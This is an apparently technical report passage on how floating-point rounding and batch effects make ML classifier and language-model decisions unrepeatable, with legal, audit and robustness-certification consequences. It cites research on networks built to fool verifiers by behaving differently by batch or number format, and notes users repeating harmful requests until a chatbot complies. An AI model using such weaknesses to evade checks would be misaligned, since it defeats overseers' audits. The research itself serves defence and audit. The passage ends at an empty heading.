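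The threshold is arguably already arbitrary for borderline cases. Two applicants who score 0.799 and 0.801 are almost equally likely to repay, yet only one gets a loan. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, call such rules "bumpy", a term from the legal scholar Adam Kolber. Kolber calls a rule bumpy if a slight change in the facts can lead to a large change in the outcome, and "smooth" if the outcome changes gradually. Many legal rules are bumpy, including liability rules under which a defendant owes either full compensation or nothing.

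If rounding varies with the batch, two applicants with the same data can get different decisions, and neither the applicants nor the bank's staff can find the reason in the application. A fixed rule, even one with an irregular boundary, would treat them the same. The harm depends on what follows the decision. A user can repeat a question that a chatbot wrongly refused, but a rejected applicant may lose a house, and a patient may not get a second assessment in time.

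Cooper and colleagues define a process as non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs. They call it stochastic if probability theory can also describe its outcomes. Drawing a random sample of training data is stochastic, because the programmer knows the probabilities. They also describe how the machine-learning library PyTorch chooses the fastest way to run a calculation during training. These choices are non-deterministic but not stochastic, because they can change the result but don't follow known probabilities.

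The paper focuses on training and treats a finished model as deterministic. The measurements in language models and text classifiers show that this holds only if the serving conditions stay fixed. Batch effects resemble the PyTorch example because the batch depends on traffic, which may not follow a simple random distribution.

Cooper and colleagues argue that courts and legal scholars should consider all the outcomes a system could have produced for a person, not only the one it did produce. In their example, two people's credit scores vary when developers retrain a model. Some of the models clearly separate the two people, while others give them the same score. With rounding, the range of outcomes is simpler. For most applicants, the decision would be the same under all realistic serving conditions, but a small group could get either decision. People in that group have a reason to complain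 whether or not the model is accurate on average.

Cooper and colleagues also question the slogan "code is law", the idea that software can regulate behaviour much as legislation does. The comparison assumes that a program always applies the same rule to the same facts. Their criticism is about machine learning in general, and unrepeatable inference would strengthen it.

### Appeals

A rejected applicant may ask the bank to check the decision, and the simplest check is to run the case again. A second rejection proves little, because the computation will usually repeat the same rounding errors under the same serving conditions.

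If the second run approves the application, the bank has two conflicting results from the same model. The second is not more reliable just because it came later, since it may only reflect a less busy server. A person can settle whether the rejection was justified by reviewing the applicant's finances. Computing the score more precisely would only show which decision the model gives under exact arithmetic, and the model is imperfect.

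Unlimited reruns would give applicants who know to resubmit an advantage over those who accept the first answer. If a borderline application passes in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, someone who submits it five times has an 83% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). The same calculation applies to a user who repeats a harmful request until a chatbot complies. If rounding were the only source of variation, repeating a request far from the boundary would not change the outcome.

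### Audits

An auditor may want to confirm that a company used the model it claims. Kasa and colleagues got identical logits under identical serving conditions, so an exact check is possible in principle. The auditor would need a record of the number format, hardware, software and batch, as well as the input. Auditors who know only the input and model have to expect some mismatches.

Suppose an auditor reruns 10,000 probe decisions in bf16 with a different batch size. At the 0.14% flip rate that Khatri measured at the prompt, about 14 decisions would differ even if the company had been honest. Comparing generated texts word for word would be far less useful, because most long answers might differ.

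Stored scores can help explain why a decision changed. If the threshold is 0.8 and the score went from 0.801 to 0.799, rounding is a plausible explanation. Rounding is much less likely to explain a change from 0.95 to 0.4, which could point to a different model, an altered input or a falsified record. If the company stored only the decisions, these two cases look the same.

Repeated runs also matter when auditors look for discrimination. *Instability Floors* (2026) examines fairness audits of language-model systems for medicine, in which researchers typically change only a patient's sex or ethnicity and check whether the recommendation changes. If recommendations also vary between identical runs, some of the apparent differences between groups are noise. The paper calls this background variation the instability floor.

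At temperature zero, the floor fell to zero for three of the four models that the researchers ran themselves and to 0.027 for the fourth. A model hosted by another company still had a floor of 0.023. The researchers could not set the temperature to zero on two other hosted systems. The paper notes that auditors of hosted services also can't control which requests share a batch. They can still measure the floor by repeating unchanged cases, then check whether the difference between groups is larger than the floor.

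### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for records and reliability only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many medical devices and the programs that assess people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary spam filters.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor how organisations operate it (*Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text).

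The act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. According to *Article 12* in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, the records of these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

This list does not include the score, the number format or the batch, so a company could record everything on it and still leave an auditor unable to reproduce a borderline match. The general duty to record relevant events is broad enough that a regulator might ask for these details, but the article does not explicitly require them.

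Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifetime. It doesn't require identical outputs for identical inputs, and a system can be consistently accurate even if many individual outputs flip. But the article does call for resilience to errors and inconsistencies within the system, which a court could read as covering flips.

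In a 2026 text, the Council of the European Union cites difficulties in implementing the act to justify targeted amendments to it. Anyone relying on either article should therefore check its current wording and starting date in the amended act.

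## Robustness guarantees that ignore rounding

Flip rates measured on ordinary traffic, where few scores are borderline, are a poor guide to the risk when someone chooses the input. Rounding might flip only 4 of a spam filter's ten million decisions, but a sender who can bring a message's score almost exactly to the 0.8 threshold can produce a borderline case every time. The risk then depends on whether the sender can find such an input and on the largest error that rounding can cause there.

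Small, deliberate changes to an input can flip a neural network's decision even in exact arithmetic. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a certain radius alters the decision for a given input. Many of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they may not hold when a computer rounds its calculations.

### The radius of a linear classifier

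For a linear classifier, the radius is the distance of the score from the threshold, divided by the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). A change of length r in the input moves the score by at most r times the norm.

Suppose the two weights are 1.2 and 1.6, so their norm is 2, and the score is 0.010 above the threshold. The radius is then 0.010 / 2 = 0.005. The shortest change that reaches the threshold lowers the first input by 0.003 and the second by 0.004. This change has a length of 0.005 and lowers the score by 1.2 × 0.003 + 1.6 × 0.004 = 0.010.

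If rounding can shift the computed score by up to 0.002, the exact score may be only 0.008 above the threshold. That margin justifies a radius of only 0.004. An input 0.0045 away could get the opposite decision, even though it is within the claimed radius of 0.005.

The radius of 0.004 applies to decisions in exact arithmetic. The computer also rounds when it processes the changed input, which can lower that input's score by another 0.002. A certificate for the computer's decisions must therefore be based on the distance minus both rounding errors, 0.004 in total, which gives a radius of 0.003. Rounding can undermine a certificate both when the radius is calculated and when the model runs.

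### False certificates

For neural networks, a program called a verifier looks for the proof. A complete verifier either proves that the decision is stable within the radius or finds an input within the radius that changes the decision. Its answers have no safety margin, so a tiny rounding error can make them wrong.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first paper to show systematically that rounding can invalidate a robustness guarantee. Jia and Rinard used the complete verifier MIPVerify on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and ran the networks with five different convolution routines. For these routines, they found pairs of images that received different labels even though MIPVerify had ruled out a change of label. They made the starting images by altering test images to lie at the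 edge of what the verifier would certify.

A year later, Zombori and colleagues showed that a verifier could fail because of its own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) write in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this work targeted numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation software. When they repeated the test on eight verifier set-ups, three still failed.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unaltered test images. They trained 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of digits, and calculated each radius with the formula above. For 44 of the classifiers, they found at least one test image with an image inside its radius that the classifier labelled differently. For the worst classifier, this was true of 23% of the test images.

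Much of this effect came from rounding in the measured distance between two images. When the team replaced the rounded distance with a guaranteed upper limit, only 11 classifiers had false certificates, and the highest rate fell to 0.16%. For neural networks, the team used only the rounded distance. One verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (16%) for an ordinarily trained network, but the rate could be much lower with the upper limit.

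Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not always enough to correct for rounding errors, because they grow with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Some of the errors were tiny, in one case in the 13th decimal place, but in an extreme linear example, in which the radius itself was above 10^16, the error reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues report that some radii are still too large after subtracting 0.1.

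### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common label. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of the copies get the leading label, the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99.4%, the radius is 0.5 × 2.52 = 1.26.

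*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example in which randomized smoothing certifies too large a radius. The input is a single pixel with a brightness of about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method certifies that the label stays the same within a radius of 1.26, but a black pixel, which is 0.82 away, gets the other label.

The proof relies on similar images sharing possible noisy copies, so that the labels for one image's copies also provide information about the other. In floating-point arithmetic, the last digits that can occur in a noisy pixel depend on the pixel's original value. The effect is small for one pixel but multiplies across an image. In a colour image with 3,072 values, the chance that a noisy copy could also have come from a certain very similar image may be only about 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or 0.0000002. A classifier that reacts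 to the last digits can then treat the two images completely differently.

Voráček and Hein had to design a classifier with this weakness. For an ordinary image classifier, their corrected method gave almost the same results as the standard one. At one noise level, 60.0% of 500 test images reached a radius of 0.5 with the corrected method, compared with 60.2% with the standard one.

The corrected method rounds each noisy pixel to a whole brightness step, which removes the revealing digits. It draws the rounded values directly with random integers instead of adding floating-point noise. In the single-pixel example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, too small to reach the black pixel. The method requires fair random bits and, in its simplest form, inputs that come in fixed steps, as digital images do.

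The correction adds almost no time if the operator reuses the same noise for every image. Certifying a small photograph then took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, compared with 31.7 seconds with fresh noise. Each certificate remains valid, but failures for different images are no longer independent. Rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate the proof, because the method treats the network as an arbitrary function and only counts its labels. But a network that later runs on different hardware may be a slightly different function.

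### Exact proofs about rounded models

A robustness certificate can be false even if it was calculated without rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof of correctness. It uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the gap between two class scores can change per unit of change in the input. It certifies a label if the gap to every other class is larger than this constant times the radius of input changes being certified.

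For a deep network, the constant is usually an overestimate, so the certificates are conservative. Murray checked whether this compensates for rounding in the network. In fp32, he found false certificates for all three image networks he tested, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The usual radii for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3, and a search around every certified test image at those radii found none.

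Murray then altered the weights so that the last layers handled very large numbers. These numbers cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic, but their rounding errors remain when the arithmetic is approximate. The digit network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at the usual radius at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For the photograph network, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. Neither good accuracy nor an exact-arithmetic certificate rules out this problem in a network from an untrusted supplier.

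Szász and colleagues tested ten set-ups of well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently depending on the number format or the order of additions. One network was 98.11% accurate when a GPU processed images in batches of ten, and 0.11% accurate when the same GPU and software processed them one at a time. Six of the ten set-ups missed this. All ten missed a network whose predictions changed between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

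Several of these verifiers account for rounding, but only to make sure that their bounds contain the exact result. As of 2026, Murray lists many verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, that still assume the network uses exact arithmetic.

### Graph networks under the worst order of additions

Robustness tests that search for adversarial examples, without proving anything, can also overlook rounding. In their 2025 study of the linear classifier, Shanmugavelu and colleagues also trained 100 copies of a ten-layer graph neural network to sort scientific papers by topic. They deliberately changed the inputs and counted the correct answers for 500 papers, using a fixed order of additions, an order that varied over 10,000 runs, and an estimate of the worst possible order.

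In the case the study highlights, the networks averaged 316 correct answers with both the fixed and the varying order of additions, but only 298 with the worst order. Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the order may overstate robustness by up to 4.6%.

This figure is a rough estimate. The counts do not match it exactly, since a fall from 316 to 298 is 5.7%, or 3.6 percentage points. With the worst order, the number of correct answers had a standard deviation of 21 across the trained copies, which is larger than the fall of 18. The estimate also assumes that any order of additions is possible, though a real GPU may never use the worst one. Other work running on a shared processor can affect the order, and therefore the decision.

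### Intervals with outward rounding

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit. The computer always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact result stays between them. With three significant digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.999 to 1.002, and the computer then rounds the upper limit up to 1.01.

Software can make a certificate safe by calculating the radius as an interval and reporting the lower end. Jin and colleagues tested this on randomly generated linear classifiers. Using the rounded distance, they had found a false certificate for about half of the classifiers with many inputs. They found none after switching to the lower end of the interval.

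The intervals widen with every operation, so the method can reject many valid certificates for large networks. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier that adds a rounding allowance to each operation. In its fp32 mode, the share of images both classified correctly and certified was 90% for handwritten digits but at most 0.02% for each of four other tasks. With exact arithmetic, the share for those four tasks would have been 41% to 74%.

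Intervals also depend on the order of additions. Suppose the one-digit computer adds 7, 4 and −5, and a filter blocks every message scoring 6 or more. A verifier that adds 4 and −5 first gets −1 and then 6, without any rounding. Its interval contains only 6, so the verifier proves that the filter blocks the message. But if the filter adds from left to right, it gets 5 and delivers the message.

Szász and colleagues prove that intervals cover the computed result if the verifier uses the same order and number format as the deployed model. This requires a fixed order, which can slow the model down, as it did in the earlier timings of graph networks. The verifier must also reproduce every relevant detail of the hardware, software and batch size, and changing any of them can invalidate the proof. If the order is unknown, the verifier would need to find the order that gives the lowest result, which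 Szász and colleagues suspect is computationally intractable in general.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of an idealised formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), a function used in some networks. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does, so a proof that relies on this property may be wrong. Program verifiers can account for such effects, but according to Murray, they solve few of the problems in a benchmark whose largest networks have only 170,000 parameters.

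### An error limit for every order

Murray's own repair works without knowing the order of additions. It uses the kind of error limit derived earlier for a sum of products, which holds for any order, and extends it layer by layer through the network. The certifier accepts a radius ε if

g − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where g is the computed gap between the two class scores and L is the Lipschitz constant. E₁ limits the rounding error in the gap for the original input, and E₂ does the same for every input within the radius. With a gap of 0.010, a constant of 2 and two errors of 0.002, ε must be below 0.003, as in the linear example.

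The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray could certify in fp32. For the last column, he also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the results to tighten the error limits.

| Task | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
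| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The photograph network loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and a small radius leaves little margin for them. The network for 62 character classes has the same architecture but loses only about one percentage point.

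The check took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of up to about three minutes for each network. It rejected all the false certificates Murray had found. It certified nothing for the altered networks at the usual radii, and nothing in fp16, where the worst-case limits are too large to be useful.

The proof assumes that the processor rounds every operation in the standard way, so it doesn't cover special GPU instructions that combine several operations. It also requires simple activation functions (the functions applied between layers) that cause no rounding. A computer has checked the proof but not the program that carries out the test.

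### Proofs for integer models

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating-point errors by using quantized networks, whose integer sums don't depend on the order of additions. The proof then has to be about the integer model, because a certificate for one version of a network does not automatically apply to another. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) treats the exact, fp32 and integer versions of a network as different functions, even though they come from the same weights.

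Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) found that a model's robustness does not always increase with the number of bits. A classifier with a single weight shows why. Suppose it flags an input x if 0.3 × x is at least 0.2, and the input is 1. The table shows the effect of rounding the weight to a given number of binary places.

| Binary places | Stored weight | Fall in x needed to reach the threshold |
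|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.36 |
| Unrounded | 0.3 | 0.33 |

If the operator requires a radius of 0.3, the classifier passes with one binary place, fails with two or three, and passes again with four. An operator who changes the number of bits therefore needs a new proof, even when adding bits.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) found that networks using fewer bits tended to resist one common type of attack better. This is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, because another attack may still succeed.

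Integer proofs also need a fixed scale factor. A proof for one scale no longer covers the result if the software recomputes the scale for each batch.

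## Repeatable arithmetic and rules for borderline cases

An operator can make the computation return the same score every time for the same input, or change how scores close to the threshold are handled. Repeatable arithmetic usually slows down every request. A rule for borderline cases affects only a few requests, but the operator needs to know how much a score can vary between runs.

### Batch-invariant kernels

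A batch-invariant kernel splits every sum the same way at any batch size, and the rest of the server has to preserve that split. In the earlier LMSYS example, the server cut the second text after 2,192 tokens because the first text had filled most of the 8,192-token chunk. In its repeatable mode, the server adds in blocks of 2,048 tokens and cuts texts only at multiples of 2,048. The first chunk then holds 2,048 tokens of the second text, and 144 places stay empty.

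Kasa and colleagues tried batch-invariant kernels on text classifiers. Each of the 64 test texts then had bit-for-bit identical logits across batch sizes, in both fp32 and bf16, and two bf16 flips disappeared. Kadadekar's refusal test had the same outcome. The kernels took about as long as ordinary ones for a single text, but 1.3 to 1.5 times as long for large batches.

The slowdown from repeatable arithmetic varies more for language models. In September 2025, LMSYS measured slowdowns of 24% to 55% for its own repeatable mode and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested the same mode on a model with 8 billion parameters and found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second.

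Under live traffic, the delays grew with the load. At 12 requests per second, the median response time rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 requests per second, it rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, probably because requests had to queue. The mode applies to a whole batch, so even when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

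*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports greater slowdowns for two larger models, each spread over four GPUs. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) compares vLLM's batch-invariant mode with its own method, which keeps the shape of the batch fixed. The last column of the table gives all results as time relative to the baseline.

| Method | Measured by | Relative time | Baseline |
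|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, text classifiers | Kasa and colleagues | 1.3–1.5 (large batches) | Ordinary kernels |
| SGLang's repeatable mode | LMSYS | 1.24–1.55 | SGLang's normal mode |
| SGLang's repeatable mode | Gond and colleagues | 1.3–1.6 | SGLang's normal mode |
| SGLang's repeatable mode | Xin and colleagues | 1.59–6.34 | SGLang's normal mode |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Xin and colleagues | 2.83–10.3 | vLLM's normal mode |
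| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Qi and colleagues | 2.15–2.22 | Fixed batch shape |
| Fixed choice of kernels | Xin and colleagues | 1.04–1.17 | Normal mode |
| Fixed batch shape | Qi and colleagues | 1.005–1.008 | Ordinary PyTorch batching |

The figures come from different models, GPUs and loads, and several come from teams promoting a faster alternative. Kasa and colleagues' result is probably the best guide for classifiers, because a classifier processes each input once and generates no text.

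### Cheaper ways to get repeatable scores

According to Xin and colleagues, many fast kernels already add numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch. Results vary because the server chooses a different kernel, or different settings for the same kernel, when the batch size changes. Their software analyses the code that makes this choice, finds the few values through which the batch can affect it, and holds them constant from before the server starts.

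The team avoids relying on two kernels to give the same result, because it can't tell from the source code whether they will. For one model, 18 settings of a kernel matched, bit for bit, the setting that SGLang's repeatable mode uses. For another model, two settings of an attention kernel differed in 31 of 32 output values.

Another approach keeps the ordinary kernels and always gives them a batch of the same shape. This works if the kernels are position-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) uses this term for kernels whose result for a request doesn't depend on its place in the batch or on the other requests, as long as the batch shape stays the same. Qi and colleagues put each text in a row whose width is a multiple of 64 tokens and keep the number of rows constant. Processing the empty places takes some extra computation, and results may still differ if the number of rows changes.

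Their tests also found variation that a fixed shape cannot prevent. On an H100 GPU, the default attention routine produced different outputs for the same prompt even when the server processed it alone. At the 280th token, one logit was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another. The difference was a single bf16 step, and two tokens swapped places. The variation stopped when the team switched that routine off. Most tests described earlier found identical results under identical conditions, but operators should check this on the system they run.

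*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the model's developers, describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead. If other teams confirm the low overhead, speed may no longer be a reason to accept batch effects.

### Fixed scales, token positions and higher precision

Batch-invariant kernels don't help when other users' requests change the scale factor of an integer model. Fixing the scale in advance does help, and it did not lower the quality of the classifiers that Kasa and colleagues tested.

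A fixed scale can cut off unusually large values. With a scale of 0.02 and whole numbers up to 127, the largest value the model can represent is 2.54, so an intermediate value of 12.7 is cut to 2.54. The sample data used to choose the scale should include unusual inputs for this reason. Computing a separate scale for each request also keeps other users' data out of the calculation.

Giving position numbers only to the real tokens removes the flips caused by padding. It also let Kasa and colleagues pad each batch only to the length of its longest text, which cut the number of padded tokens to about a quarter and raised throughput 2.0 to 2.5 times. But the model has to be trained with this numbering. Applying it to models trained with the old positions lowered accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points.

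More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer but doesn't make scores fully repeatable. Computing only the final logits in fp32 removes exact ties and adds little work because it affects one layer. Yuan and colleagues propose a more thorough compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in fp32. For a small classifier, running everything in fp32 may be the simplest remedy, since changing the batch size in fp32 flipped no labels in the earlier tests.

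All these remedies depend on the operator knowing what the server runs. A useful record includes the processor model and count, the number format, the versions of drivers, libraries and optional packages, the chosen kernels, the batch limits, the padding rule and any scale factors.

### What a repeatable score does not settle

Repeatable arithmetic gives a borderline case the same answer every time, though that answer can still be wrong. Two loan applicants with identical data get the same decision, resubmitting an unchanged application no longer helps, and an auditor can reproduce the result. These benefits last only while the server setup stays the same. The guarantee from Xin and colleagues applies to one combination of software version, GPU type and division of work between GPUs. Qi and colleagues also require the same number format and batch size.

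A change of server can flip many borderline decisions at once. Installing batch-invariant kernels to make the arithmetic repeatable can do the same. In tests by Kasa and colleagues, switching a generative classifier from ordinary to batch-invariant kernels in bf16, at a fixed batch size, moved its logits by up to 0.219 and flipped 2 of 64 labels. An operator who needs continuity should compare old and new decisions before the switch, as with a retrained model.

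### Recomputing scores near the threshold

An operator can keep a fast server whose results vary and recompute only the scores close to the threshold. Let ŝ be the fast score, t the threshold and w a chosen distance. If |ŝ − t| is greater than w, the fast decision stands. Otherwise, the program recomputes the score in a fixed reference setting, for example in fp32, one text at a time, on a particular type of processor, and uses that result.

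If the fast and reference scores never differ by more than w, the final decision is always the one the reference setting would give. When a fast score is more than w from the threshold, the reference score is on the same side, and the program recomputes all other scores in the reference setting. A text's fast score may vary, so the program may recompute it on one day but not on another, but the final decision stays the same as long as the reference setting is repeatable.

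The program recomputes about 2w × f(t) of all cases, by the density formula, or 0.8% when the density is 0.5 and w = 0.008. For a classifier that picks the highest of several logits, the program should recompute whenever the gap between the top two is at most twice the largest possible error.

Choosing w involves a tradeoff. The table uses the earlier spam filter, with ten million messages, a density of 0.5 and differences that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002. Its last column shows the expected number of messages whose final decision differs from the reference decision.

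| w | Messages recomputed | Flips that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 8,000 |
| 0.002 | 20,000 | about 1,700 |
| 0.004 | 40,000 | about 170 |
| 0.006 | 60,000 | about 8 |
| 0.008 | 80,000 | fewer than 1 |

Real differences can include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the program could miss more flips. Setting w from the worst-case limits derived earlier would prevent this, but for deep networks in 16-bit formats those limits are often so large that the program would recompute everything. In practice, an operator has to choose w from measured differences, so the result is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

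Kasa and colleagues tested this method on film reviews with a GPT-2 classifier. The fast setting used bf16 and batches of 32, and the reference setting used fp32 and one text at a time. They chose the cut-offs on 547 reviews and tested them on another 1,274.

| Decision | Reviews recomputed | Flips caught |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely class | 286 (22%) | 44 of 44 |
| Probability above or below 0.8 | 51 (4%) | 18 of 21 |

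For the most likely class, none of the 44 flips were missed, but the true share of missed flips could still be about 7%. The first set of reviews contained fewer flips than the team had planned, which made the choice of cut-offs unreliable. At the 0.8 threshold, three flips were missed because their scores had moved farther than the cut-off allowed.

Catching the last few flips requires much more recomputation. In another comparison, recomputing 7.1% of cases would have caught 95% of the 375 flips, but catching all of them would have required recomputing 13.8%. These figures are optimistic because the team chose the cut-offs on the same cases it used to evaluate them.

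A recomputation rate of 22% may also cancel out the savings. If computing one text alone in fp32 took five times as long as computing it in a large bf16 batch, recomputing 22% of the texts would more than double the total compute time. Batch-invariant kernels would then take less compute. Recomputation works best when numerical differences are small or few scores lie near the threshold.

### Exact tests in geometry and checks of generated text

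Geometry programs have used a similar method since the 1990s. They often have to determine which side of a line a point lies on, which they do from the sign of a short formula. The method in Jonathan Shewchuk's *Adaptive Precision Floating-Point Arithmetic and Fast Robust Geometric Predicates* (1997) first computes the formula in ordinary arithmetic and compares the absolute value of the result with an error limit. If it is larger than the limit, the sign is certain. Otherwise, the program computes more digits in stages, reusing its earlier work, until the sign is certain or the result is exactly zero.

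As with a linear classifier, the exact value has a finite number of digits, so the program always finishes. A neural network usually contains exponentials or square roots, and nobody has a practical way to compute its exact score. Its reference setting is therefore an agreed convention. Following it is enough to make decisions consistent, but doesn't prove that they match exact arithmetic.

For generated text, Gond and colleagues check every token before the user sees it, instead of looking for small margins. The server generates a stretch of text in the usual fast way, then runs the same tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed shape. If the check produces a different token, the server keeps the text before that point, uses the token from the check and continues from there.

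This method needs no estimate of the error. The server recomputed at most 11% of tokens when every request had to be repeatable, in tests where all requests were available from the start. An operator can switch the check on for individual requests. With one such request among 11, the server produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 in SGLang's repeatable mode.

Checking takes little extra time here because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time. A classifier already processes the whole text at once, so checking every case would roughly double the work. Recomputing only cases with small margins makes more sense for classifiers.

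### Referral to a person

A program can also leave borderline cases undecided and refer them to a person. C. K. Chow worked out when a program should do this in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If a wrong decision is ten times as bad as a referral, the program should refer every case in which its best guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A calibrated spam filter would then deliver messages with a spam probability below 0.1, remove those above 0.9 and refer the rest.

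Referral replaces one boundary with two. A message with a probability of 0.5 now goes to a person however its score is rounded, but rounding can still switch a message close to 0.9 between review and removal. At exactly 0.9, removal has an average cost of 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as review. Review may delay a message, but rounding no longer switches one directly from the inbox to removal.

Referring borderline cases to people can even increase the number of flips. Suppose the spam filter with a threshold of 0.8 refers messages that score between 0.792 and 0.808. By the flip-rate formula, about 8,000 of the ten million messages change treatment at each edge, 16,000 in total. But a message changes from automatic delivery to automatic removal only if its score moves by at least 0.016, eight times the standard deviation of the differences. People have to review about 80,000 messages under this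 rule.

If rounding is the only concern, recomputing those 80,000 scores with more digits takes less work than having people review them. But a person can find out whether a message is actually spam, which more digits cannot do. Referral to a person therefore suits decisions such as loans and diagnoses, where the model's predictions are uncertain in borderline cases. It helps little if reviewers just confirm the program's output.

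### Guard bands

Manufacturers face a similar problem when they measure parts. The guide *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (JCGM 106, 2012) describes how to allow for measurement error with a guard band. Suppose a shaft may be at most 10 mm thick and the measurement can be off by up to 0.02 mm. With a guard band of 0.02 mm, an inspector accepts only shafts that measure 9.98 mm or less. The inspector will then never accept a shaft that is too thick, but will reject some good ones.

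A safety classifier can use the same idea. Suppose a service must block every request with an exact score of 0.8 or more, and the computed score can be off by at most 0.01. The service can then block every request with a computed score of 0.79 or more, which makes the range from 0.79 to 0.8 the guard band. No dangerous request then gets through because of rounding, though one still can if the model scores it too low.

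Decisions still flip for requests with computed scores around 0.79, so the guard band doesn't make them repeatable. But all of these requests have exact scores of at most 0.8, so the service avoids the error its operators consider worse. With a density of 0.5, the guard band blocks another 0.5% of all requests. It therefore makes sense when one type of mistake does much more harm than the other.

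### Hysteresis for repeated decisions

Some systems classify the same thing repeatedly. A hospital monitor might recompute a patient's risk every minute and sound an alarm when the score reaches 0.8. If the patient's condition is stable but the computed scores are 0.799, 0.801, 0.7995 and 0.8005, the alarm switches on, off and on again.

Thermostats avoid this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. The monitor could start the alarm at 0.82 and stop it only when the score falls below 0.78. The four scores above would then not change the alarm's state. If each score is off by at most e and the two thresholds are more than 2e apart, rounding alone cannot make the alarm switch back and forth.

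With hysteresis, the decision also depends on past scores. Two patients with a score of 0.80 can have different alarm states because one had a higher score an hour ago. A single flip can also last longer. If one server computes 0.8201 and another 0.8199, only the first starts the alarm, and the two may disagree until the score leaves the range between the thresholds. Hysteresis doesn't help with a decision made only once, such as whether to approve a loan, because there is no earlier state to use.

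### A gradual, randomized rule

A filter could raise the probability of removal steadily from 0% at a score of 0.78 to 100% at 0.82, instead of switching from "deliver" to "remove" at 0.8. A message that scores 0.7999 would then have a 49.75% chance of removal, and one that scores 0.8001 would have a 50.25% chance, although each message would still be either delivered or removed.

Drawing a new random number for every run would make decisions much less repeatable. At a score of 0.8, two runs would disagree half the time. With a density of 0.5 around the threshold, about 67,000 of ten million messages would get different decisions in two runs, compared with 8,000 from rounding alone. The filter should therefore derive the random number from the message and a secret key, so the same message always gets the same number.

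This is equivalent to giving each message its own fixed threshold between 0.78 and 0.82. Rounding can still move a score across that threshold, and if scores are equally dense throughout the range, the expected number of flips is unchanged. But the rule prevents many messages with the same score from flipping together. It also stops a sender from learning one precise threshold and aiming just below it.

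Randomization may be acceptable for choosing which payments to inspect, but it is harder to defend when a bank has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. Where possible, the consequence can instead change gradually with the score. For example, a platform can show a post to fewer people the more doubtful it is, so a small change in the score has only a small effect.

### Rounding before the comparison

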